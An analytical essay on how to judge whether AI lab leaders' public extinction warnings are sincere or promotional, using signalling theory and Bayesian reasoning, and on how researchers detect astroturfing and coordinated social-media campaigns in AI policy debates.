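# Telling sincere AI risk warnings from promotion, and assessing astroturfing in AI policy debates

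## The accusation and the terms of the dispute

The leaders of several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, publicly warn that AI could cause human extinction. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, calling on the world to treat that danger as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies continued to build AI models. Companies seldom talk about their own products this way, and many people have taken the warnings as a sales pitch, while others think the speakers are sincere. In a similar dispute over AI policy, people who want strict rules and people who want few accuse each other of manufacturing public support.

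Two terms recur in both disputes. A *risk warning* is a public statement that AI could cause catastrophe, including human extinction. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### What the warnings are supposed to gain

The accusation comes in four versions, which differ in what the speaker allegedly gains from the warning: a reputation for powerful products, less scrutiny of present harms, favourable laws, or money and staff.

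The simplest accusation is product hype. A machine that could end civilisation must be very capable, so a company that warns of the danger also advertises the capability. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that software that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, make an academic version of the argument. Sociologists usually describe a moral panic as politicians and the press stirring up alarm about a marginal group. Here, Luccioni and LaCroix argue, the alarm comes from the people who sell the product, and it serves as evidence of the product's power and market value.

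Danger and usefulness are different things, though, and most industries with a dangerous product have played the danger down. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses the labs of manipulation but remarks that even the nuclear power industry never tried this trick. The technology columnist Brian Merchant answered this objection in 2023 by arguing that a company selling fearsome power need not worry about frightening its customers, a point Nirit Weiss-Blatt took up in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. That may be true of customers, but the company still has to worry about frightening legislators.

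One version of the accusation is that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from what AI does now. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that dealing with biased systems, surveillance, job losses and energy use would cost the industry real money, whereas "mitigating extinction" might amount to white papers, workshops and some donations to computer science labs. Calo answered the objection that society can attend to both by saying that money and attention are finite.

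Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested each premise of this version in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. As they reconstruct it, talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns both corporate messaging and legislators' attention towards the future. These four effects then crowd out attention to present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They granted that investment has soared and that executives are prominent voices in policy debates, but they found no good evidence that talk of existential risk was the cause. In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, the opposite of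 what the argument predicts. They do allow for some distraction, since a regulator who puts effort into cleaning biased training data has less for other work, and Calo's point about finite resources holds to that extent. Their evidence also predates the much louder warnings of 2026.

Regulatory capture happens when regulation ends up serving the firms it governs, for instance by burdening their smaller rivals. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which rejects the whole accusation, calls this its most popular version. In May 2023 a researcher writing in The Conversation pointed out that most of the methods behind ChatGPT were already in print, so competitors could copy them and free alternatives would soon appear. A memo that had apparently leaked from Google read, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI," using business slang for protection against competitors.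 Altman had suggested that the US government license trusted developers to train AI models. Legislators frightened by warnings about AI might adopt such rules and so give established developers the protection they lacked.

Whether they would depends on the law. Luccioni and LaCroix say that licences, computing-power thresholds and compliance costs may favour the established labs, depending on their design. A rule that applies only to the largest models burdens the big labs and spares everyone else. This version of the accusation therefore needs evidence about which laws the labs wanted, and a frightening speech doesn't provide it.

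The remaining version of the accusation is that talk of doom attracts investors and recruits. In *Ask Me Anything!*, Jascha Bareis examined company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and New York Times coverage from November 2022 to August 2024 to find out how ChatGPT became a sensation. Bareis argues that start-ups that lose money need venture capital, which goes to those who promise to overturn everything, and that predictions of doom and paradise both attract the attention they need to get it. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, makes a similar case about stories of AI agents going rogue, and Weiss-Blatt adds that the prospect of superintelligence appeals to future employees as well as investors. But Bareis collected no investment figures. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a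 year to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think ChatGPT explains both the increase in funding and the alarm about extinction.

### From "criti-hype" to "doom trolling"

The suspicion is older than ChatGPT and was first directed at outside critics. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, published an essay on "criti-hype", which he defined as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Richard Seymour, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, Jacobin, 2026). One of his examples was Tristan Harris, a campaigner against social media, who spoke of designers putting unintended thoughts into two billion heads. Vinsel objected that Harris had no evidence that designers can do this. A critic who assumes they can is repeating the company's own pitch to advertisers, while calling it sinister.

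By October 2026 the word's meaning had changed. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for hyperbolic *self*-criticism that promotes the power of technology. Jones is accusing insiders of salesmanship, not outsiders of credulity as Vinsel was. That is a claim about motive, so it needs different evidence.

Two open letters from 2023 fall between these uses. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter, excerpted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They called the letter fearmongering and hype about imaginary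 digital minds, and said it left out exploited workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who replied, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's account of AI benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation was a major donor to the institute.

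The pause letter, however, fits the accusation poorly. No executive from the major AI companies backed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), and it asked those companies to stop. If it served a commercial interest, it more likely helped a latecomer who wanted time to catch up. Musk reportedly went on to back a ChatGPT competitor, though that does not establish why he signed.

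The extinction statement of May 2023 fitted the charge much better, because the heads of the labs signed it and it did not ask them to stop anything. Merchant had already argued, as the Los Angeles Times recalled, that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for the head of OpenAI. Yet the signers also included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, none of whom was selling a chatbot. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, answered the distraction charge in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, saying that governments and industry should deal with misinformation and misuse as well as the threat to human existence.

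A stronger version of the accusation appeared in April 2026, when Kayser-Bril, writing for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, compared the labs with the cigarette companies whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research. On this account, AI firms use speculative harms to distract from proven ones, much as tobacco firms cast doubt on a proven harm. Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly the order of events. European officials used to discuss AI risk without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the President of the European Commission repeated the words of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules, and some months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. This sequence is compatible with the theory but also with several other explanations.

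In June, Cal Newport's *Dear AI Companies* named the practice "doom trolling". Companies that do it "solemnly describe the harms that their models will cause, while acting helpless", a phrase that appears in Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'*. Newport, a computer scientist, imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the labs believe their warnings, the only moral course is to stop building and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of shareholders. The labs' usual reply, which Seymour also reports, is that if conscientious people stay out, worse people will build the technology. Even if that reply is self-serving, a person might sincerely believe it. Newport's argument may therefore show that the labs are behaving badly,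 but not whether they believe their warnings.

Another round of the dispute followed in the autumn, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and several lab leaders called for slower AI development. Most of the essays by Seymour, Marx, Serazio and Jones respond to the events of those weeks.

### What counts as astroturfing

An organisation astroturfs when it runs or pays for a campaign and makes it look like independent public opinion. The term comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because the campaign is a fake grassroots movement. The deception is about who is behind the campaign, so its message may still be true.

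Suppose a lab wants a licensing law. It can publish a frightening report under its own name, which is public relations. It can send declared lobbyists to legislators, or fund a think tank that lists the lab among its donors, so that readers can take the funding into account. A hundred researchers with no tie to the lab may also give the same warning because they have read the same papers. None of this is astroturfing. It becomes astroturfing if the lab pays video makers to voice the fear as though they had arrived at it themselves, or sets up a parents' association and hides the source of its budget. Such an association is a *front group*, an organisation that presents itself as independent while serving an undisclosed sponsor. The same distinctions apply to a lab that wants no AI law at all, and opponents of regulation are accused of running supposedly independent campaigns that are fronts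 for AI companies.

Safety advocates face the accusation too. Weiss-Blatt accuses some of them of running "Panic-as-a-Business" and points out that Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Readers of the pause letter would want to know about that donation, but an advocate whose large donors are publicly known is doing funded advocacy, not astroturfing. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz came closer to an astroturfing charge in May 2023, when he called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and wondered whether its campaign was linked to the executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times made clear that he was speculating. The Center had confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, which rules out invented supporters but doesn't show who its donors were.

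*Coordination* means that people arrange what they say or when they say it. It is a weaker finding than astroturfing. Every open letter involves coordination, since somebody drafts the text and gathers the names. People can also put out similar messages without coordinating. Kayser-Bril considers whether AI executives agreed on their strategy at a secret meeting in spring 2023, but thinks it more likely that each of them saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead.

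### Belief, secrecy and truth

People in this dispute often treat three separate questions as one: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether someone covertly arranged or paid for the message, and whether the warning is true.

Whether a warning is sincere, whether it is astroturfed and whether it is true are separate questions. A researcher who is convinced that AI will end in disaster may hire a publicist to get on television and still be sincere. She may also be wrong, because she has misjudged what the machines can do. A maker of smoke alarms might pay an actor to pose as a worried neighbour and tell the street that old wiring causes fires. The warning is true, even though the campaign is astroturfing and the actor does not care about wiring.

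The accusers disagree about the motives behind the warnings. Calo thinks most of the 2023 signers are genuinely concerned, and Seymour does not doubt the good faith of the Anthropic researchers he criticises. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. Luccioni and LaCroix go further and describe an industry elite that deliberately cultivates alarm. Bareis raises a possibility besides honesty and lying, which is that people who drive hype may not care whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit this way. Alexander is answering the claim that the warnings are a plot to raise the companies' value. His main evidence is that outside experts share the worry and that lab leaders voiced it before they had companies. If this evidence holds up, it weakens the charge of pretence but not Serazio's point, because a sincere warning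 can still help to sell AI.

### When motive matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*. For example, Risto Uuk, second author on Swoboda and colleagues' critique of the distraction argument, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and has an obvious stake in the answer. That is a good reason to check whether Newsom signed those bills and vetoed the other one, but no reason to think he didn't. Applied evenly, the same reasoning would also dismiss the sceptics' claims. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who is not worried about extinction, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion.

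A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. Anyone can check a published argument about why a machine might resist being switched off, whoever wrote it, and other researchers can rerun a published experiment. But listeners have to rely on trust when a lab reports alarming behaviour in a model it has not released, or when an insider puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent based on experience that outsiders lack. How much trust is warranted then depends partly on what the speaker stands to gain. At most, a bad motive makes the testimony worthless as evidence; it does not show that the claim is false. A buyer who knows that a dealer would praise a car in any condition still has to inspect the car to find out whether it is sound.

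## Theory: what words and costly acts reveal about motive

Economists have long studied what a listener can learn from a speaker who might gain by misleading them. They call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A *costly signal* is an act requiring a sacrifice that a sincere person would accept and a pretender usually would not. A speech about extinction is close to cheap talk, while forfeiting equity or delaying a training run may be a costly signal.

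### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk can be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant, Sally, and a company with one demanding job and one undemanding job. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her performance, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the company learns nothing.

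Most speakers fall somewhere between these cases. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed an informed speaker who sends a message to a listener, whose decision then affects them both. They found that the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the listener learns less as the two parties' preferences diverge.

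A simple version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An expert knows the number, and a government wants to match its level of precaution to it. The expert wants precaution to be 0.1 higher than the danger warrants, and the government knows this. Exact figures are useless because the expert would inflate them and the government would discount them, but she can still credibly say whether the danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The government responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the expert would like precaution of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.3 she does better by saying "low" and above it by saying "high", so she has no reason to lie. For a bias of *b*, the dividing line falls at 1/2 − 2*b*. When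 the bias reaches 0.25, the line reaches zero and the government learns nothing from what she says.

In this example "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so the expert's alarm is honest but imprecise. Her "low" is more informative because it covers a narrower range. A statement therefore tells us more when it goes against the speaker's leaning, as when someone who leans towards reassurance gives a warning. This is harder to apply to AI because the government in the model knows which way the expert leans, whereas people disagree about which way the labs lean. A lab may gain by sounding dangerous if it wants its products to seem powerful, or by sounding safe if it fears regulation.

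In practice, listeners start from the literal meaning of a claim and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin show that ignoring everything lab leaders say is also always a consistent strategy, because a speaker nobody listens to may as well babble, and nobody has a reason to listen to babble. But they think this is absurd when the two sides share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. Lab leaders share at least one interest with their audience, since they would die in an extinction too.

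All of this applies only to statements that the listener can't check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from claims that a speaker can invent freely to verifiable information, which a speaker can withhold but not falsify. An executive's private estimate of the chance of extinction is near the first end, and a published experiment is near the second.

### The separating condition

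Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can identify able workers when everyone claims to be able. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able worker is worth 1. Education doesn't make either worker more productive, but *y* units of it cost the able worker *y*/2 and the less able worker *y*. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching that level earns a worker an extra 1. If the level is between 1 and 2 units, reaching it costs the able worker less than 1 and the less able worker more than 1, so only the able worker reaches it and employers can tell the two apart. If the level is below 1 unit, both workers reach it, and if it is above 2, neither does.

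This is the *separating condition*: the act must pay for the sincere person and not for the pretender. In Spence's example the two pay different prices. With AI warnings, the difference is more likely to be in what they get back. Suppose two labs postpone a model and each loses sales worth *C*. Both receive public credit worth *R*. The lab that believes its own warnings also gets a lower chance of disaster, which it values at *V*. Postponement separates the two labs when

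*R* < *C* < *R* + *V*.

If the public credit exceeds the lost sales, the pretender postpones too. If the lost sales exceed everything the sincere lab gains by postponing, neither lab postpones, and an observer can't tell from the lack of a delay which one is sincere.

An act can't separate sincere people from pretenders if it is equally easy and equally rewarding for both. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) applies this point to companies that exaggerate their skill with AI. Generative AI lets any company produce impressive technical prose at almost no cost, so investors can't use it to identify the companies with real skill. An essay about extinction has the same weakness, because a pretender can write one as easily as a believer.

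Costs also differ in when they fall due. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four forms in a brief on signalling intentions in AI:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be costly to break, such as a promise to test models.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** committing to pay over time, for example for continuing verification of AI systems.
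- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models that people can interpret more easily.

Reducible costs, which can be recovered later, are probably the weakest evidence of sincerity, because a company that expects its money back can spend it without believing in the danger. A promise is also weak evidence until the company has to give something up to keep it.

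What readers can infer from a lab's warning depends heavily on the public credit the lab gets for it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the lab publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. If the lab's only return from warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, its willingness to bear the costs shows that the warning reduces the risk by more than the rival's faster research increases it. That inference fails if the lab also gains publicity or a subsidy by warning. In Ding's numerical example, warnings slightly reduce the risk of an accident when the lab's total return from warning is 4, and increase it when the return is 7.

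Ding starts with a dispute between two labs. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and restricted access to the model. OpenAI's chief executive, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Anthropic's announcement contained a warning and benchmark results, so it could both protect users and advertise the model.

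### A worked example

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of evidence by how much more probable that evidence is under one explanation than under another. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a lab leader is either sincere, meaning she believes her warnings, or strategic, meaning she issues them for gain without believing them. Before seeing any evidence, we think the two are equally likely. A sincere leader would warn the public with probability 0.9, and a strategic leader with probability 0.6. A sincere leader would give up a fortune over the issue with probability 0.1, and a strategic leader with probability 0.005.

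| Observation | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Likelihood ratio | Chance she is sincere, from even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| She does not warn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| She gives up a fortune | 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | about 95% |
| She keeps the fortune | 0.9 | 0.995 | about 0.9 | about 47% |

A leader's warning is very weak evidence of sincerity, because most pretenders would warn too. Giving up a fortune is strong evidence even though few sincere leaders would do it, because pretenders would do it far less often. Since most sincere leaders would keep the fortune, keeping it is almost no evidence of pretence.

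Newport's argument that believers would stop building also depends on how many sincere leaders would stop. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be sincere or pretending. If nine sincere leaders in ten would stop, and almost no pretenders would, then a leader who carries on has only about a 9 per cent chance of being sincere. If only one sincere leader in ten would stop, her carrying on is almost no evidence either way. So the disagreement is about what a sincere person would do in her position, and in particular how many sincere people would accept the argument that someone worse would build the technology instead.

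Repeating a warning adds little evidence that it is sincere. Suppose the leader writes one speech and gives it in ten interviews. Once we have heard it, we expect to hear it again whether or not she believes it, so each repetition has a ratio close to 1 and the chance that she is sincere stays near 60 per cent. If we treated the interviews as independent evidence, we would multiply 1.5 by itself ten times, get about 58, and wrongly put the chance at 98 per cent.

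Costly acts can have a common cause too. Suppose a lab delays a model and gives outside testers an extra month with it, and each act taken alone has a ratio of 20. Multiplying the ratios gives 400, or a probability of more than 99 per cent that the lab is sincere. But if labs that delay a model nearly always extend the testing as well, whatever their motives, because the model is available anyway, the extra month is no further evidence of sincerity and the probability stays at about 95 per cent. The correct ratio for the second act is its probability *given the first act* if the lab is sincere, divided by the same probability if the lab is strategic. And if a shortage of chips caused the delay, the delay itself should not have been given a ratio of 20.

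### When belief and interest point the same way

The example leaves out the possibility that the leader believes her warning and also uses it strategically. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, and a leader who is both sincere and strategic would give up a fortune with probability 0.05, then seeing the leader give one up reduces the chance that she is merely pretending to about 3 per cent. The chance that she is both sincere and strategic is still about 32 per cent. A sacrifice is therefore good evidence of belief, but much weaker evidence that belief is the only motive.

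Political coalitions often include both people who believe in a cause and people who profit from it. The best-known account of this is *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) by Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the US Federal Trade Commission. Yandle observed that Baptists supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drink, while bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold drink illegally and the laws closed their competitors. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he argued that durable social regulation needs both kinds of supporter, since neither moral argument nor political money succeeds alone.

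In one of his examples, court decisions and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl put more than five million acres of federal forest out of loggers' reach in the early 1990s. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres. Lumber prices soared, and the company's quarterly profit rose 81 per cent. We can't tell from that profit whether the owl needed protection or whether the environmentalists meant what they said. If nearly every lasting regulation enriches somebody, finding someone who profits from one is weak evidence that its moral supporters are pretending.

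Yandle thought the details of a rule were more revealing. Bootleggers want to stop their competitors from selling alcohol on Sunday but have no interest in stopping Sunday drinking. He looked for signs such as exemptions for existing firms, stricter standards for new ones, and requirements to use a particular technology, which help a firm that already owns it. He also described bootleggers who dress as Baptists. In 1998, American corn growers defending a tax subsidy for ethanol took up global warming as an argument for it.

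The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in 2023, comparing calls for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, which had both true believers and profiteers (Fortune, 2023). He made the comparison on a podcast sponsored by his own investment firm, which has an interest in light regulation of the start-ups it funds. The theory applies just as well to campaigns against a law, where people who sincerely value free enterprise may be allied with companies that want to avoid the expense of complying.

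In AI debates, critics often cast one person in both roles. In 2026 Amodei wrote that the risks had arrived and that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* objected in its headline that his fears "conveniently crush his competition". On Yandle's approach, one would examine the text of the rules Amodei supports and whom they burden.

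An honest belief can also be influenced by the believer's interests. Incentives can *select* people who already hold a convenient belief. Someone who thinks advanced AI is a fantasy, or that nobody should build it, is unlikely to found a lab to build it. Someone who thinks it is dangerous but safer in their own hands might. An industry could fill up with such people without anyone lying. Incentives can also *shape* a belief after someone takes the job. An executive who has staked her career on a lab has a strong reason to find the arguments for continuing persuasive. I expect this self-deception to affect the belief that "we should be the ones to build it" more than the belief that "this could kill everyone".

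Costly acts can't expose self-deception, because someone who has talked herself into a belief will make sacrifices for it as readily as any other believer. Self-deception still matters when judging whether her warning is true. If her situation would have led her to the same belief whether or not the danger was real, her belief is no evidence of danger.

### Where costly acts mislead

Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. Lab leaders speak in public often enough to build one, and a reputation for caution can be worth money to them. Suppose a delay costs a lab $100 million in sales but brings in $150 million in contracts from cautious customers. A pretender would delay too, because *R* exceeds *C* and the delay is profitable. Sacrifices that people make privately and expect no one to discover are better evidence because they earn little public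 credit.

The cost also has to be large for the person who pays it. Ten million dollars might be an engineer's entire savings and a trivial sum to a billionaire. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a version of this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that look large today may come to look trivial. A state with aggressive plans could also accept the losses from restraint until it had the advantage, then break its word. A lab that expects to dominate a vast market could reason the same way.

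Patell and Guest add that an honest signal can go out of date, because governments change personnel and people change their aims. A founder's sacrifice in a lab's first year is therefore good evidence about the founder at that time but much weaker evidence about the company ten years later.

Other accusations fail because no observation could count against them. A critic might say that labs warn of extinction to sell their products, and then, when a lab stops warning, say that it is hiding the danger to protect its sales. Either charge could be true of a particular lab, but warning and silence can't both be evidence of bad faith. In the invented example, a warning raises the chance of sincerity from 50 to 60 per cent, so silence must lower it, in this case to 20 per cent. A critic who thinks that pretenders warn more often than believers can count warnings against a lab, but must then count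 silence in its favour. Likewise, the labs' defenders can't treat every warning as candour and every reassurance as prudent restraint.

Labs may also stay silent for innocent, or at least ordinary commercial, reasons. In Ding's model, labs with a valuable lead lose more when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In one version of the numerical example, 18 per cent of advanced labs with evidence of a hazard publish it, compared with 28 per cent of other labs with the same evidence.

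### Observations that would favour each hypothesis

An account of a speaker's motives is testable only if it makes some observations more likely than rival accounts do. The table lists the main observations for each account.

| Hypothesis | Observations that would favour it |
| --- | --- |
| Sincere | The speaker gave the same warning before she had anything to sell. She repeats it in private and when it costs her sales. She accepts losses that she does not publicise, and supports rules that burden her own company more than its rivals. |
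| Strategic | Her private messages contradict her public warnings. The warnings grow louder before fundraising rounds or votes and fade afterwards. Her sacrifices are small for her or quickly repay themselves, and she supports only the rules that hurt her rivals. |
| Both sincere and strategic | Her private messages express real fear and also discuss how to make use of it. She accepts serious costs but chooses the most profitable moment to speak. She supports strict rules and bargains for details that favour her company. |
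| Sincere, with a belief that her interests selected or shaped | Her private and public statements agree, but her views shift when her job or investments change. People who know as much as she does and have different interests reach different conclusions. |

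## Account and timing data: how coordinated campaigns are detected

A speaker's sacrifices may show whether she believes her warning, but not whether the hundred accounts repeating it belong to different people. To check, researchers look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. If forty strangers share the same article about AI risk at 9:02, and did the same with a different article the day before, somebody probably arranged it or one person runs all forty accounts.

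### From shared traces to suspicious clusters

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general detection method and shows that several earlier detectors were special cases of it. The investigator first guesses what a campaign would have trouble hiding, then chooses a matching *trace*, such as identical text, the same link or image, or reposts of the same message within seconds or minutes of each other.

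Investigators next list the traces each account left and score every pair of accounts by how many they share. One common score divides the number of traces that both accounts left by the number that either left. If one account posted ten links and another posted eight, with six in common, the score is 6/12, or 0.5. Investigators usually give popular items less weight, because thousands of unconnected people may share a famous news story but few will share the same obscure post.

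The next step, and the hardest, is estimating how alike two unconnected accounts would be. If two accounts each posted at random in 20 of the 720 two-minute slots in a day, they would coincide in 20 × 20 / 720 slots, or about 0.6 of a slot, on average, so twelve coincidences would be far beyond chance. Real accounts don't post at random, however. Two Californians who follow AI are awake during the same hours and both post when a lab announces a model, so shared interest alone might produce several coincidences. An *embargo*, an agreement that a journalist given news early will publish only at a set time, can lead a dozen newspapers to publish in the same minute without any deceit. Any interpretation of the timing of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread has to allow for such explanations.

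A formal test would randomly reassign traces to accounts thousands of times and count how often a pair is linked as strongly as in the real data. Pacheco and colleagues proposed this test but left it for later work. In three of their five case studies, they instead kept only the strongest 0.5 or 1 per cent of links. This kind of cut-off always returns the most similar accounts, even if the data set contains no campaign.

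Finally, someone has to read what the accounts in each cluster posted. In tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that used the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster on one day contained 404 accounts calling for stricter gun control. They had tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent the president a message after gun deaths. These accounts were coordinated, but many may have belonged to real supporters who had signed up for the app. The researchers also found a smaller cluster by tracking account names, and it looks much more suspicious. Its six accounts passed seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seemed to be raising money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents.

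Coordination can also occur on both sides of a dispute. Among accounts posting images of the Hong Kong protests, the same researchers found one coordinated cluster that supported the protesters and two that opposed them. An investigator who examined only the side they distrusted would have missed the coordination on the other.

### What an account's history can show

A recent creation date is weak evidence of coordination by itself, because people often join a platform when something makes them want to speak. Forty accounts that were created in the same week and post only about one AI bill are stronger evidence. A sudden jump in followers is also ambiguous, since it may come from bought followers or from one popular post.

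Name changes can be more revealing. Each account on Twitter, now X, has a permanent number, but its user can change its public name, and another account can then take the old name. Pacheco and colleagues searched 54 million records from a bot-detection service and found 7,879 accounts that had shared names with others. In March 2017, for example, 23 accounts took the same name within five days, perhaps to keep using a persona after people had reported it for abuse.

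X now displays some of this history in an account-information panel, introduced in late 2025, that lists when an account joined, the country or region it appears to operate from, and how often it has changed its username. Travel or a virtual private network can make the location wrong. If an account that claims to belong to a worried parent in Ohio actually operates from another continent, its owner has misled readers, but the panel doesn't show whether anyone paid for the posts.

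A long silence followed by a burst of activity, or a switch from family photographs to political links, may mean that an account has a new owner or a new purpose. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*. They wrote each account's activity as a string of symbols, with different letters for posts, reposts and replies, and dots for long pauses. They then cut the string into sessions and measured how much the sessions differed. One measure uses file compression. If a second session repeats the first, the two compressed together take up little more space than the first compressed alone.

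Ordinary users changed moderately, while some bots hardly changed and others changed drastically. Accounts in the same campaign changed in similar ways. The researchers tested the method on 32 covert campaigns from Twitter's data, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign with the share of campaign accounts that get flagged. The method averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for a detector of synchronised activity and 0.53 for one that looked for shared reposts.

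That test was easier than a real investigation because it used equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, and the software learned from other accounts already known to belong to the same campaign. Someone investigating a new campaign has no such list. Repetitive behaviour can also be innocent. Ariyarathne and colleagues use the Fox News account as an example of an automated pattern, but nobody is deceived about who runs it.

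### Tests on campaigns already exposed

Detection software will return suspicious clusters whether or not a campaign exists, so researchers need cases they can verify from another source. In one such case, South Korea's secret service tried to influence the 2012 national elections with accounts that posed as ordinary citizens. The account names came from agents' laptops and appeared in court documents. Keller, Schoch, Stier and Yang (2020), in *Political astroturfing on Twitter*, used this list to show that central coordination left patterns that distinguished the agents from ordinary users. Bots made up only a small part of the campaign.

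The same four researchers then tried the method on campaigns in many countries, in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022). They expected similar patterns everywhere because organisers hire agents who don't necessarily care about the cause, and can't watch them all the time. The agents therefore do as little as they can get away with. They copy and paste messages, post from several accounts at once and stop when the working day ends.

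The researchers collected 46 campaigns, 45 of which Twitter had exposed, and focused on the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They linked two accounts if both posted the same original text within a minute, or if both reposted the same message within a minute on at least ten occasions. On average, this rule identified 74 per cent of a campaign's accounts.

A detection rule is useful only if it rarely flags ordinary users. For a smaller group of campaigns, Schoch and colleagues therefore compared the campaign's accounts with users from the same country who posted about as often, and with a stricter sample who had also used the campaign's hashtags at the same time. In the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, the rule flagged more than 80 per cent of the campaign's accounts and about 1 per cent of comparison users. It also linked accounts posing as Black Lives Matter activists to accounts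 posing as Trump supporters. The researchers also examined a genuine German campaign in which people posted personal messages encouraging vaccination. Its participants showed about as little coordination, by this measure, as random users.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence may be circular. Twitter doesn't reveal exactly how it finds covert campaigns, and if it looked for the same patterns, the method would find them again in Twitter's data. The South Korean case doesn't have this problem, but it is only one case. Twitter's data also excludes campaigns that Twitter never caught, which were probably better hidden, so the 74 per cent figure may overstate how well the method works.

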